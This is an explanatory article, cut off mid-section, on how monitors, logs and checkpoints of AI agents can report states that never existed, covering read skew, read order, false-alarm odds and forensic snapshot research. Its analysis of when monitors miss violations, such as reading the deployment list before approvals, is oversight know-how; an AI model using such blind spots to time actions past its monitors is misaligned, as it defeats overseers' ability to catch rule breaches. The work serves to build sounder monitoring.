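# Can monitors and audit logs of AI agents report states that never existed?

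## What do monitors and audit logs of an AI agent read?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, run a command or query a web service. The program carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses the next step. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these tool calls as the only way an agent can observe or change anything outside its conversation. Companies run agents on code repositories, server clusters and shared documents, sometimes for hours, and the people responsible for them need to know what an agent has done and what the current situation is. They use monitors, logs and audits, which all read the agent's state, meaning the contents of its files, the approvals in force, the list of what it has deployed and the text the model is working from.

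That state is spread across many places, and it changes. An observer (any monitor, logger, checkpointing tool or auditor, human or automatic) usually has to fetch the values one after another while the agent keeps working. For example, a monitor might read the list of approved releases and, two seconds later, the list of deployed ones. If a manager approves a release and the agent then deploys it within those two seconds, the monitor reports an unapproved release in production, even though the release was approved before it was deployed.

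### Where the state sits

A language model by itself turns text into text. A harness does the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between model calls. This code parses the model's tool calls, runs them, formats the results, assembles the next prompt, condenses old history, and reads and writes memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes validation, recovery from failures and the rules for when to stop. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs the company's models in such a harness. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, if a user tells the agent to fix failing tests, it may run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The edits are saved on disk, and the error messages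 become part of the conversation.

Shah and Kathrotia sort these places into four stores. The *working context* is the prompt the model is currently working from, together with the server's cached computations for that prompt (the KV cache). It holds instructions, tool descriptions, recalled memories, a condensed version of older turns and recent tool results. The *session history* is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and processes for a coding agent, or pages and browser sessions for a web agent. *Persistent memory* keeps facts, past episodes and learned procedures after the run ends.

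The harness also needs its own store for active approvals and the audit log, because the agent can alter its environment and memory, and a rollback truncates the session history. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, takes a still broader view of lasting state. It includes task ledgers, permissions, credentials and the triggers that start an agent, since any of these can shape or authorise the agent's next action.

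Several stores often hold copies of the same fact, made at different times. When an agent reads a configuration file, the text enters the working context and the transcript, and the harness may later include it in a summary or a memory record. If the file then changes, the copies stay the same. Lyu and colleagues call the value that a read returns an "immutable perception". An agent that read v0 keeps reasoning from v0 after the real value has become v1, until it reads again or receives a message about the change. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. An auditor who asks what the configuration was at the time of an action may therefore mean either the file or the copy the model acted on, which can differ. A memory file can also differ from what the model saw. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory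 file at the start of a session, whichever comes first, so a longer file contains records that were not in the model's prompt at that point.

Shah and Kathrotia's "environment" is broad enough to include a payment provider or a company database, but these need separate treatment because the harness does not own them. The harness can request a value over the network, but it cannot stop the service's other customers from writing, copy the service's disk, or restore the service to an earlier state. Anthropic warns users that checkpoints do not cover actions on databases, APIs and deployments, and Lyu and colleagues similarly note that an agent framework cannot fork production databases or active clusters. Ding and colleagues give more everyday examples, including a calendar reminder and a partially completed purchase. The agent's record of the purchase is stored separately from the purchase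 itself, so an observer has to read both.

### Who reads it, and when

A live monitor polls the current values every second or every minute and compares them with its rules. It doesn't detect a file that the agent creates and deletes between two polls.

A logger runs on events. Whenever a message or tool call passes through the harness, code in the harness appends an entry to the log. Claude Code writes its session file this way, and Shah and Kathrotia want harnesses to write a tamper-evident record at every transfer between stores. Such logs cover only what passes through the harness, so a process that the agent started an hour ago can keep rewriting files without producing a new entry. Some monitors also run on events instead of a timer. For example, in one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

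A checkpoint is a saved copy of part of the agent's state, from which someone can inspect or resume it. Claude Code makes one at every user prompt and keeps the file snapshots for the 100 most recent. Anthropic says these checkpoints usually miss changes made to files by shell commands and by most sub-agents (helper agents to which the main agent hands a subtask). They also usually miss changes by people or other sessions, unless those changes happen to touch the same files. Restoring a checkpoint returns the tracked files to their old contents but leaves the other files as they are, so the disk may then hold a combination of file contents that never existed on it before.

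An auditor working after the fact reads the records other observers left and the state of the environment at the time of the audit. The main difficulty is working out when events happened. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent trajectories through a rule-checking monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. An auditor can put the entries in such a log in order, but needs more evidence to match an entry to a version of a file or to a change in someone else's database.

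### Why reading takes time

The observer needs several operations to read a prompt, a directory tree, a process table and a remote database. It opens files one at a time, sends queries and waits for the network. The *read window* is the time between its first and last reads for one report. Any change during that window can make earlier values inconsistent with later ones.

For a script the window is short. Five reads of 10 milliseconds each, back to back, take 50 milliseconds. Things look different when the observer is itself a language model that reads one item, reasons about it and then picks the next. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, put inference at seconds to minutes and tool execution at milliseconds. They have working agents in mind, but a model that does the monitoring pays the same price. With n reads of duration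 r, and a pause g for inference between one read and the next, the window is

$$W = n r + (n-1) g$$

With five reads and ten seconds of inference in each gap, the model's W is just over 40 seconds, about 800 times the script's. If something writes to the state every 20 seconds on average, roughly one script window in 400 contains a write, while the model's window contains an average of two. These figures are illustrative, and many writes are harmless because they don't change anything the report covers.

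Lyu and colleagues observe that language-model agents read aggressively, searching entire repositories, listing whole namespaces and fetching the surrounding context. A monitoring model with the same habits makes the problem worse because it collects more early values that can go out of date before it finishes reading.

A designer can avoid most of this by having a script collect all the data and pass it to the model in one prompt. Inference then starts after the last read, so it no longer lengthens the time between the first and last reads. It still delays the verdict, so the verdict concerns a state that is seconds or minutes old.

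### What changes in the meantime

If nothing writes during the read window, the order of the reads doesn't matter. When an agent runs one tool call at a time on files that nobody else touches, the files don't change between calls, so an observer who does all the reads between two calls gets a state that really existed. Many current agents leave few such gaps.

A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and the harness may run them in parallel. Commands can leave processes running in the background, such as a development server or a long build. Claude Code's sub-agents work in their own context windows and return a summary, so their tool calls do not appear in the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Glossary* also describes agent teams, in which several independent sessions share a task list. Lyu and colleagues list other products that use multiple agents: OpenAI's Codex and the code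 editor Cursor let several agents work in the background at once, and Kimi Agent Swarm can put up to a hundred on a single job. People and programs unconnected to the agent can also make changes, such as a colleague who edits the same file.

Yang and colleagues divide state by who can write it. Only the agent directly modifies its local state, such as its context window, whereas any agent can modify the environment, which they define to include other agents' mailboxes. The context is also easier to observe than the environment. The harness mostly appends to it, so someone who reads it mid-run gets a correct record up to that point. The exception is compaction, when the harness replaces old turns with a summary.

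Lyu and colleagues ran two agents at the same time on a live Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines). A faulty rollout had left three services on a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B was preparing a canary for one of the three, a second copy of the service that would later take a small share of live traffic. A listed the deployments and found three bad ones. At 4.5 seconds B read the service's image, still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident and left it on the bad image. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good image. Both agents reported success, so an overseer who relied on their reports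 would have missed the bad canary.

### Names for what goes wrong

An *invariant* is a relation between parts of the state that should hold at all times, such as "the canary runs the same image as the live service". Many of an overseer's rules are invariants, for example "every deployed release has an entry in the approvals file". In *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) write an invariant for databases as a condition C(DB), and require that every transaction that starts with the condition true also ends with it true. The condition can still be false during the transaction, after the first of two writes and before the second, and an accurate reading taken then shows a violation.

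A *torn read* returns a single value that is part old and part new. For example, a monitor that opens the approvals file while the agent is rewriting it can get the first half of the new list and the second half of the old. Duffy (2008), in *violating type safety with torn reads*, describes reads of a program's memory that return some bits from before an update and some from after. The POSIX standard for operating systems requires that a reader get all of a write or none of it, but Kara (2020), in *Re: the "read" syscall sees partial effects of the "write" syscall*, told the Linux kernel mailing list that, as far as he knew, XFS was the only Linux filesystem that follows the rule. In practice, he wrote, the guarantee covers one page of memory at a time, typically 4 kilobytes. A monitor can therefore get a torn read of an approvals file longer than one page.

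*Read skew* can occur even when every value read was completely written. The observer reads the approvals file before an update and the deployment list after it, so each reading is correct but the two come from different states. Berenson and colleagues give the example of two bank accounts holding 50 each. A reader gets 50 from the first account, another transaction then moves 40 from the first to the second and commits, and the reader gets 90 from the second. The reader's total is 140, though the two accounts together never held more than 100. In the simplest form of read skew, a reader fetches the same item twice and gets two different values.

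A *stale read* is a value that was correct when the observer read it but has since changed. For example, a monitor reads a service address in config.yaml, the agent then changes the address, and the monitor's report still gives the old one. A stale report may correctly describe an earlier moment, whereas a skewed report may not match the state at any moment. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) gives an exact test for staleness. Its system records the version of each file an agent reads, and accepts a later write by that agent only if all those files are still at the recorded versions.

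A conflict check that runs only on writes can miss stale reads, which matters for an observer because it mostly reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a case in which one agent wrote a ticket twice, and another read the first version and passed the matter on. The runtime checked for conflicts only in operations that wrote something, so it did not check the second agent's read. Fetching the fresh value afterwards does not repair everything. Concord, the system tested in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), leaves summaries, plans and decisions unchanged if they are based on a stale observation.

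The last term, *happened-before*, describes the order of events. Lamport (1978) defined it without using clocks in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Event a happened before event b if both belong to the same process and a comes first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Writing a file and then reading it can count as sending and receiving a message. So if an agent writes an approval record, and a deployment script reads that record and starts the release, the approval happened before the release. A report that contains the release but not the approval shows an effect without its cause. Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. If two sub-agents edit separate files and exchange nothing, their edits are concurrent even if the timestamps are a minute apart, whether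 the sub-agents run on a single computer or across a network.

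## Can several reads add up to a state that never existed?

Yes, and two correct reads are enough. Suppose file A holds the number of the newest approved version of a program, and file D holds the number of the deployed version. Both numbers are 7. A manager approves version 8, and the agent sets A to 8, deploys the new version and then sets D to 8. A monitor checks that D is never greater than A.

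During this update, the files pass through the states 7/7, 8/7 and 8/8, where the first number is the approved version and the second is the deployed version. Suppose an observer reads A and gets 7, the agent then makes both changes, and the observer reads D and gets 8. The observer reports 7/8, which means that version 8 is running but only version 7 is approved. The files were never in that state, and the agent followed the rule throughout.

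This is read skew, as in the bank-account example from Berenson and colleagues. Each read can fall before the agent changes A, between the two writes, or after the agent changes D, which makes six cases:

| First read | Second read | Report, reading A first | Report, reading D first |
|---|---|---|---|
| before A changes | before A changes | 7/7 | 7/7 |
| before A changes | between the writes | 7/7 | 8/7 |
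| before A changes | after D changes | **7/8** | 8/7 |
| between the writes | between the writes | 8/7 | 8/7 |
| between the writes | after D changes | 8/8 | 8/7 |
| after D changes | after D changes | 8/8 | 8/8 |

Only one entry is a combination that never existed, but several others are stale by the time the observer finishes. In the second row, for example, an observer who reads A first reports 7/7 although A has already risen to 8.

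The values 7 and 8 don't show that the reading went wrong, because an agent that really had deployed version 8 without approval would produce the same two values.

Agent checkpoints can have the same problem. *Planarian* (2026) proposes a "statepoint", a restorable version of an agent's files and running processes together with the state of the outside services the agent has changed. The local and remote parts must reflect the same point in time, because parts captured independently "could describe an environment that never existed". The approval example fits this case if A is a file in the agent's sandbox and D is a value the observer must request from a hosting service.

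### What the order of the reads decides

The last column of the table never shows 7/8. This holds more generally, as long as both numbers only rise. A(t) and D(t) are the values at time t, and the observer makes the first read at t₁ and the second at t₂. There is a violation at time t if D(t) > A(t).

An observer who reads A first compares A(t₁) with D(t₂). Suppose a violation is in force at some moment t between t₁ and t₂, or at either read. Since neither number falls,

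$$D(t_2) \ge D(t) > A(t) \ge A(t_1)$$

and the observer raises an alarm. Reading A first therefore misses no violation in force at either read, and it also catches one that begins and ends between them. The cost is false alarms such as 7/8.

An observer who reads D first compares D(t₁) with A(t₂), and raises an alarm only if D(t₁) > A(t₂). In that case, for every moment t from the first read to the second,

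$$D(t) \ge D(t_1) > A(t_2) \ge A(t)$$

so a violation was in force the whole time. Reading D first raises no false alarms, but it can miss violations. Suppose the agent deploys version 8 without approval and the observer reads D as 8. If the manager approves version 8 after the fact, the observer then reads A as 8 and reports nothing. The observer also misses an unapproved deployment that happens just after the read of D. Even a violation that lasts for the whole read window can escape. If the files stand at 7/8 and D rises to 9 before A rises to 8, the observer ends up comparing an 8 with an 8.

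The same proof works for lists that only grow. If every deployed release must be on the approved list, a monitor that reads the approved list first will catch every breach during its read window but will sometimes report one that never happened. Programmers may set the order without thinking about it. For example, a script that opens files alphabetically reads `approvals.json` before `deployments.json`, so it can raise these false alarms.

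An observer who avoids false alarms may still report a state that never existed. Suppose the observer reads D as 7. The agent then approves and deploys version 8 and, after that, records the approval of version 9. The observer now reads A as 9 and reports 9/7, but D was already 8 when A reached 9, so this combination never existed. The observer is still correct to conclude that nothing unapproved is running.

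*Concurrent Reading and Writing of Clocks* (Lamport, 1990) accepts fictitious values of this harmless kind. In its example, one program updates a clock's digits while another reads them one by one. If the clock changes from 11:57 to 12:04 during the read, reading the digits without precautions can give 12:57 or 11:04. Lamport requires only that the result lie between 11:57 and 12:04. His algorithm for a clock with two parts can return 12:00, which the clock never showed but which is accurate enough for telling the time.

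The rule about reading order also comes from Lamport. In his 1977 paper *On Concurrent Reading and Writing*, he showed that a reader who overlaps with a writer can avoid getting too large a number if the writer writes the digits in one direction and the reader reads them in the other. The later paper has a theorem for any number of items: if a writer always updates them in one order and a reader reads them in the opposite order, each item read comes from the same version as the previous one or a later version. In the example, the agent writes A and then D. By the time an observer can see version 8 in D, the agent has finished writing 8 to A, so an observer who reads A afterwards gets 8 or more. In a longer chain such as ticket, approval, build and deployment, the observer would start at the deployment and work back to the ticket.

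Lamport's theorem doesn't require the values to rise, but it does require the writer to follow the order. That assumption is awkward for a monitor meant to catch an agent that deploys before getting approval or without it. The proof with rising numbers doesn't assume the agent writes in any particular order, so it also covers an agent that breaks the rule.

It fails, however, once a value can fall. Suppose both files stand at 8 and the observer reads D. The agent then rolls the deployment back to version 7, the manager withdraws the approval of version 8, and the observer reads A as 7. The report is again 7/8, even though the observer read D first. Rollbacks can also hide a violation from an observer who reads A first, if the agent removes the unapproved version before the observer reads D. A team can keep the numbers rising by giving each rollback a new version number, for example by releasing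 the contents of version 7 as version 9.

### How likely is a false alarm?

The odds depend on how long the read window is compared with the time a deployment takes. Suppose approvals arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each deployment follows its approval after a fixed delay d. The observer reads A, waits for a time W and reads D. A false alarm needs an approval that comes after the read of A and early enough for its deployment to finish before the read of D. Such an approval must fall within the first W − d of the read window. If W is no longer than d, there is no room for one. Otherwise the chance that at least one approval falls in that stretch is

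$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda (W-d)}$$

If there are six approvals a minute (λ = 0.1 per second) and a delay of 5 seconds, the probability of a false alarm is zero for a 2-second window, about 0.39 for 10 seconds, and 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 0.92, for 30 seconds. A language model that reads A, spends 30 seconds reasoning and then reads D will therefore report a violation in about 92 of 100 checks on an agent that never breaks the rule. At one check a minute, that is about 55 false alarms an hour.

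An alarm from this monitor is very weak evidence of a violation. A real violation always triggers an alarm, but an innocent agent triggers one with probability 0.92, so an alarm is only about 1.09 times as likely when there is a violation as when there is none. Silence rules out a violation at any moment in the 30 seconds, but the monitor is silent in only 8 out of 100 checks on an innocent agent.

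The formula assumes that approvals arrive independently of one another and of the monitor's timetable, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that every deployment takes exactly d, that several can be under way at once, and that each read is instantaneous and returns a whole value. Real approvals often come in bursts, for example when a manager works through a queue after lunch, so the risk is higher during the burst and lower for the rest of the day. If the agent's activity triggers the monitor, the reads tend to happen when the values are changing, and the formula no longer applies.

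The probability of exactly zero depends on the fixed delay. If deployment times vary independently, let F(u) be the share of deployments that finish within u seconds, and let D hold the highest version deployed so far. The probability becomes

$$1 - \exp\left(-\lambda \int_0^W F(u)\,du\right)$$

For exponentially distributed delays with a mean of 5 seconds, a 2-second window now gives a false alarm in about 3.5% of checks, because some deployments finish almost at once. A 30-second window still gives one in about 92% of checks. A short window therefore protects against false alarms only if the designer knows how fast the fastest updates are, which can't be worked out from the average delay alone.

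An observer who reads D first also misses more violations when the window is long. Suppose the agent deploys a version without approval and the manager approves it m seconds later, with no other changes in between. The observer notices only if both reads fall within those m seconds, so the check must start in the first m − W seconds. If checks start every 60 seconds and the violation lasts 40 seconds, the chance of catching it is 38 in 60 with a 2-second window and 10 in 60 with a 30-second window. An observer who reads A first has m + W seconds in which to start a successful check. That observer has a 42 in 60 chance of catching the violation with the short window and is certain to catch it with the long one, although most alarms from the long window would be false.

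### When does a snapshot count as true?

Forensic investigators worked on this question before anyone had to monitor AI agents, because they often have to copy a computer's main memory while it is running. Pagani, Fedorov and Balzarotti (2019), in *Introducing the Temporal Dimension to Memory Forensics*, compare the result to a blurred, long-exposure picture of a moving target. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, gave the first formal criteria for a sound copy. One criterion, atomicity, comes from the theory of distributed systems and requires that a snapshot never contain an effect without its cause.

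Pagani and colleagues called this definition elegant but extremely difficult to measure, since hardly anyone can list all the causal relationships in a complex system. They proposed "time consistency" instead. A set of memory pages is time-consistent if all the copied contents were in memory together at some moment during the copying. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025) formally defined this idea in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* and worked out how their definitions relate to the causal criterion. The definitions had already appeared in slides from the forensics conference DFRWS (2022).

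Ottmann and colleagues describe storage as a set R of regions, each of which holds one value at a time. For every region r, a snapshot s records the value, s(r).v, and the time at which the observer copied it, s(r).t. They had memory and disks in mind, but the definitions also make sense if a region is a file, a database row or an approval record. The definitions assume that operations on each region happen one at a time and that there is a common clock, which agents on several machines may not have.

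In the approval example, suppose the agent sets A to 8 at second 1 and D to 8 at second 6. The observer reads A at second 0 and D at second 7, so the snapshot is s(A) = (7, 0) and s(D) = (8, 7).

A snapshot is *instantaneous* if the observer copied every region at the same time:

$$\forall r, r' \in R:\; s(r).t = s(r').t$$

The example fails this standard because 0 and 7 are different times. An observer usually has to stop the whole system to meet it, for example by pausing a virtual machine.

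A *point-in-time snapshot*, which Ottmann and colleagues call quasi-instantaneous, may have different read times. It only has to contain the same values as some instantaneous snapshot s′ would have:

$$\exists s' \text{ instantaneous}:\; \forall r \in R:\; s'(r).v = s(r).v$$

The example fails again because A held 7 only until second 1 and D held 8 only from second 6. If the observer had read D at second 0 and A at second 7, the snapshot would have been 8/7, which was the true state from second 1 to second 6. That snapshot would qualify even though neither read took place during those five seconds.

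A *causally consistent snapshot* has to respect the happened-before order. In this model, operations on the same region take the place of messages, so the earlier one happened before the later one. Let E(s) be the set of operations up to the moment of copying in each region. The snapshot is causally consistent if, for all operations e and f,

$$f \in E(s) \text{ and } e \to f \;\Rightarrow\; e \in E(s)$$

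The snapshot 7/8 fails here too, because it includes the write to D but not the same agent's earlier write to A.

An auditor who knows when each value began and ended can test whether the values form a point-in-time snapshot. If each value held for one unbroken period, they all existed at once if and only if the latest beginning came before the earliest end. In the example, the latest beginning is second 6 and the earliest end is second 1, so the values never all existed at once. Comparing every pair of values also works, because one of the pairs contains the value that began last and the value that ended first.

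Comparing only some of the pairs isn't enough. Pagani and colleagues give an example with three pages of memory. The first holds a pointer to a record on the second, and the record gives the length of some text that begins on the third. The first page is time-consistent with each of the other two, but the copied length and text come from different times. An audit that compares each item with the approvals file, but not with the other items, can miss this kind of mismatch.

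### Possible states that never held

A snapshot can satisfy the causal criterion and still show a state that never existed. Ottmann and colleagues demonstrate this with two independent changes to two regions, and their example can be adapted to permissions. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to have network access and customer credentials at the same time. The agent starts with network access and no credentials. At second 1, an administrator switches off the network access. At second 6, another administrator, who doesn't know about the first change, grants the credentials. An observer reads the network setting at second 0 and finds it on, then reads the credentials at second 7 and finds that the agent has them.

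The observer reports that the agent has both network access and the credentials. It never had both, because the network access had been off for five seconds when the credentials arrived. The snapshot is still causally consistent, because it includes the grant but not the switch-off, and the switch-off didn't cause the grant. If the second administrator had granted the credentials six seconds earlier, the forbidden state would have existed, even with everything else about the two changes the same.

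Such a report is false as a claim about what happened, and nobody should use it to show that the agent could have sent customer data out. But an overseer can still learn from it that only lucky timing kept the two permissions apart. Suppose the second administrator's script had checked that the network was off before it granted the credentials. Because the check is an operation on the network setting, it would have formed a causal chain from the switch-off to the grant. A snapshot that included the grant but not the switch-off would then be causally inconsistent, and an observer whose method guarantees causal consistency could never report it.

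This makes causal consistency a weak standard for auditing the past on a single machine. It was designed for systems without a common clock, where several orders of events fit the evidence equally well. On a machine with a clock, the auditor can often find out which of the possible states occurred, and a point-in-time snapshot uses that extra information.

### Why fresh values matter

The implication in the other direction can fail when values return to what they were before. If values never repeat, it holds, because every cause had already happened by the moment when all the values in the snapshot existed together.

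Suppose agents may deploy only while a flag is set to "open". At second 0, the observer reads the flag as closed. A manager opens it at second 1, the agent deploys version 8 at second 3, and the manager closes the flag again at second 5. At second 7, the observer reads the deployed version as 8. "Closed, version 8" is a point-in-time snapshot, since both values were true from second 5 onwards. But because the observer read the flag before the manager opened it, the snapshot reflects the deployment and misses the opening that allowed it. An auditor who treated the two reads as a sequence of events would wrongly conclude that the agent deployed while the flag was closed.

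Ottmann and colleagues rule this out by requiring every operation to be "uniquely modifying", meaning that it changes the region to a value the region has never held before, as adding one to a counter does. Under this condition, every point-in-time snapshot is also causally consistent.

For any point-in-time snapshot s, there is by definition an instantaneous snapshot s′ with the same values. Since s′ shows everything at a single moment, and a cause comes before its effect, s′ can't contain an effect without its cause. No value ever occurs twice in the same region, so equal values mean that s and s′ include the same operations in every region. Therefore s can't contain an effect without its cause either.

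With numbered settings, the manager's flag would go from "closed 1" to "open 2" to "closed 3". The observer would report "closed 1, version 8", a combination that never existed, and an auditor with the change history could see that the flag's value was out of date at the time of the deployment. A hash of the file's contents couldn't replace the number, because restoring the old contents restores the old hash. Agents often work with values that recur, such as a status that alternates between idle and running, or a temporary file that a script deletes and recreates under the same name. Numbering doesn't guarantee that a causally consistent report describes a state that existed. Even if both administrators had numbered their settings, the observer's report on network access and credentials would still have been causally consistent and fictitious.

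A point-in-time snapshot leaves open which moment it shows. Often an overseer wants the state at a chosen time τ, such as the moment of an alarm. Ottmann and colleagues call this requirement permissive integrity. If m(r, τ) is the true content of region r at time τ, every value copied later must satisfy

$$s(r).v = m(r,\tau)$$

Any snapshot that does so is also a point-in-time snapshot, since its values existed together at τ. But a point-in-time snapshot doesn't always do so, because its values may have existed together at a different moment.

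In *Evaluating atomicity, and integrity of correct memory acquisition methods*, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) illustrate the difference between a copy's consistency and its closeness to the starting state. Their example has four memory regions, each with a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 with every clock tick. A copy with the values 42, 42, 42 and 42 is consistent but 42 ticks late. A copy with 0, 0, 40 and 0 is on average closer to the starting state, but it mixes two moments 40 ticks apart. Copy-on-write can capture the starting state itself while the system keeps running.

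## How often has this been measured?

Researchers have counted mixed states in two settings. Forensic researchers examined copies of the main memory of running computers and found values from different moments in about half of the copies in some experiments and in every copy in another. Security researchers saved and restored the state of AI agents, and their counts depended mostly on which parts of the state a checkpoint covered. A search of arXiv papers since June 2025 found no study that ran a monitor alongside a working agent and counted the reports that matched no real state. Any estimate for monitors therefore has to start from the other two settings.

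### Memory dumps of running computers

A memory dump is a file with the contents of a computer's main memory. Investigators make dumps to find malware or encryption keys that never reach the disk. Most tools copy the memory in address order, one 4 KiB page at a time, while the machine keeps running. Even a machine with only 4 GiB has about a million pages, so the read window lasts minutes.

For years the evidence of errors in memory dumps came from analysts who had encountered them. Case and Richard reported in 2017 that at least 20% of dumps had inconsistent page tables, which a processor uses to find a program's data in physical memory. Le Berre reported in 2018 that one in five acquisitions produced a corrupted dump. In *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025), Oliveri and Balzarotti cite both figures and argue that analysts had noticed only a small part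 of the problem.

To count the rest, they ran the computer as a virtual machine and recorded it with PANDA, a tool that can replay the recording and intercept every write to memory. In their main tests, they started the dump from inside the virtual machine, as an investigator would on a physical computer. During the replay, their software tracked pairs of items in which one contains a pointer (a memory address) to the other. It recorded the target's contents when the dump tool copied the pointer and again when the tool copied the target. If the contents differed, the target had changed in between.

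On idle machines, 26.7% of the pointers in the Windows 10 kernel (the core of the operating system) failed this test, compared with 14.6% in Linux and 11.2% in VxWorks, a system for industrial devices. These figures are upper limits. The software in this first experiment simulated the dump and compared whole pages, so it counted any change on the target's page. It could also misidentify an ordinary large number as a pointer.

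On Windows, a pointer and its target were on average 1,740 MiB apart, so the two reads were several minutes apart. The VxWorks figure is surprisingly high, given that linked items were only 14 MiB apart and the kernel wrote to just 145 different pages a minute. Presumably many of the pointers lead to those few pages. A monitor that reads only five files has a similar problem if the agent keeps editing those five.

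Oliveri and Balzarotti then made ten memory dumps of a Linux desktop with a browser, an office suite, an email client and a PDF reader open. Each dump began after 30 minutes without user activity, and the dumps took about nine minutes on average. All ten had errors in the page tables, from 3 in the best dump to 569 in the worst. The errors affected the private memory of 2 to 26 of the roughly 210 processes. In two dumps, pieces of one program's memory seemed to belong to another program. In one of these, LibreOffice and the email client Thunderbird appeared to contain memory from the program that manages the graphical desktop. An investigator could mistake this for injected code.

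In the same ten dumps, they checked 17 types of Linux kernel record that a widely used forensic program reads, covering processes, files and network connections. Their counts add up to between 1,802 and 21,408 inconsistencies per dump, although the paper's text gives the minimum as 1,950. At least one inconsistency appeared in 22.6% of the records of running processes, 1.0% of those for open files and none of those for process privileges. The two dumps with the most inconsistencies were also the two where the kernel created and deleted the most records during copying.

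In about 77% of these cases, the pointer still led to the right record, but the record's contents had changed between the two reads. In the others, it led to memory that the kernel had since reused, or to a page that the tool had copied before the record existed. An analyst can sometimes detect a pointer that leads to the wrong kind of data, but a changed record is much harder to detect because its contents look normal.

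### Did the copied values ever exist together?

The 77% includes an unknown number of harmless cases. Oliveri and Balzarotti's method counts an inconsistency whenever the target changes between the two reads. But if the item with the pointer stayed the same throughout, both values were true together when the tool copied the target, so the dump shows a state that did exist.

In *As if Time Had Stopped*, Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the values copied into a memory dump had ever existed together. They wrote a program that keeps a list of 100 items, removes items at random and puts them back. With every change, the program takes the next number from a shared counter, writes it into the item and adds an entry to a history. After making a dump, the researchers found the item in it with the highest number and used the history to look up the state of all the other items when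 that number was written. If the dump contained an older version of any of them, the values had never existed together.

The experiment compared three conditions, with ten dumps in each. With the machine frozen, no dump contained values that had never existed together. With the machine running but doing little else, five did. Seven did when eight threads were changing the list while a search ran through the whole disk, a video played in the browser and someone typed in a word processor. The average number of outdated items per dump rose from 0.8 on the quiet machine to 13.8 on the busy one.

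Ten dumps are too few to give reliable percentages. The 95% confidence intervals run from 19% to 81% for the quiet machine and from 35% to 93% for the busy one, so the experiment doesn't show that activity spoils more dumps. It does suggest that a spoiled dump has more outdated items when the machine is busy, since one dump of the busy machine had 37 and no dump of the quiet machine had more than 3.

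The position of the items in memory also seems to matter. On the busy machine, the items in the three clean dumps were spread over about 4,400, 12,100 and 82,500 pages. In the six worst dumps, the spread ranged from about 79,000 to 423,000 pages. One of the six had a relatively small spread but still contained 15 outdated items. A gap of 72,745 pages separated them from the newest item, and by the time the tool had crossed it, the outdated copies were between 42 and 367 updates behind. A monitor would make the equivalent mistake if it read the approvals file, then a large source directory, and only then the deployment list. Reading related items back to back takes no extra work and shortens the relevant part of the read window.

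Larger samples also show high rates of inconsistency. In *An Experimental Assessment of Inconsistencies in Memory Forensics*, Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling examined 360 memory dumps of a running Linux system. Almost a third had an empty list of processes, which is impossible on a running computer, and almost half of the dumps they could analyse had some inconsistency. In *Causal Inconsistencies are Normal in Windows Memory Dumps (too)*, Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues found that causal inconsistencies are also normal in dumps of Windows 10.

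### How far the dump results apply to monitors

The rates don't apply to agents, because the length of the read and the number of writes are both very different. In Oliveri and Balzarotti's recording, an idle Linux kernel wrote to its memory about 1.2 billion times a minute, and the later dumps took around nine minutes. A script that checks a few files in a fraction of a second will rarely overlap with any of an agent's writes. A monitoring model that takes half an hour to read through a repository is much closer to the conditions of a dump.

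A dump tool is also limited because it copies pages by address, regardless of which ones are related. A monitor can avoid this limitation because its designer usually knows which items belong together and can set the reading order accordingly.

Oliveri and Balzarotti regard most of their results as a best case for dumps, because PANDA can emulate only one processor core, their machine had little memory, and nobody was using it during the copy. A server with many cores that has to keep running would change its memory faster. The nearest equivalent to such a server among agents is a harness that runs tool calls in parallel, or a team of agents that share one repository, since both have more writers and fewer pauses between writes.

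The dump tool also changes the memory while it copies it, a problem that applies to any observer working inside the system it observes. On a machine with 4 GiB of memory, the kernel wrote to about 574,000 different pages while one common tool was running, and to about 797,000 with a tool that does its work outside the kernel. The destination of the copy made an even bigger difference. On a machine with 1 GiB, or about 262,000 pages, saving the dump to a disk in the ordinary way changed roughly 249,000 pages, whereas sending it over the network changed 488. An agent monitor that writes its reports into the agent's working directory interferes in a similar way if, for example, the agent lists that directory or a background process rebuilds the project whenever a file appears there.

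### Checkpoints of AI agents

A checkpoint contains much less than a memory dump, and the designer decides what goes into it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "recovery boundary" for the part of the state that a checkpoint restores. They tested five agent systems with three kinds of boundary. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own records, such as messages and task progress. Hermes and Cline save project files. E2B saves the entire isolated environment in which an agent works (the sandbox), including memory and running processes.

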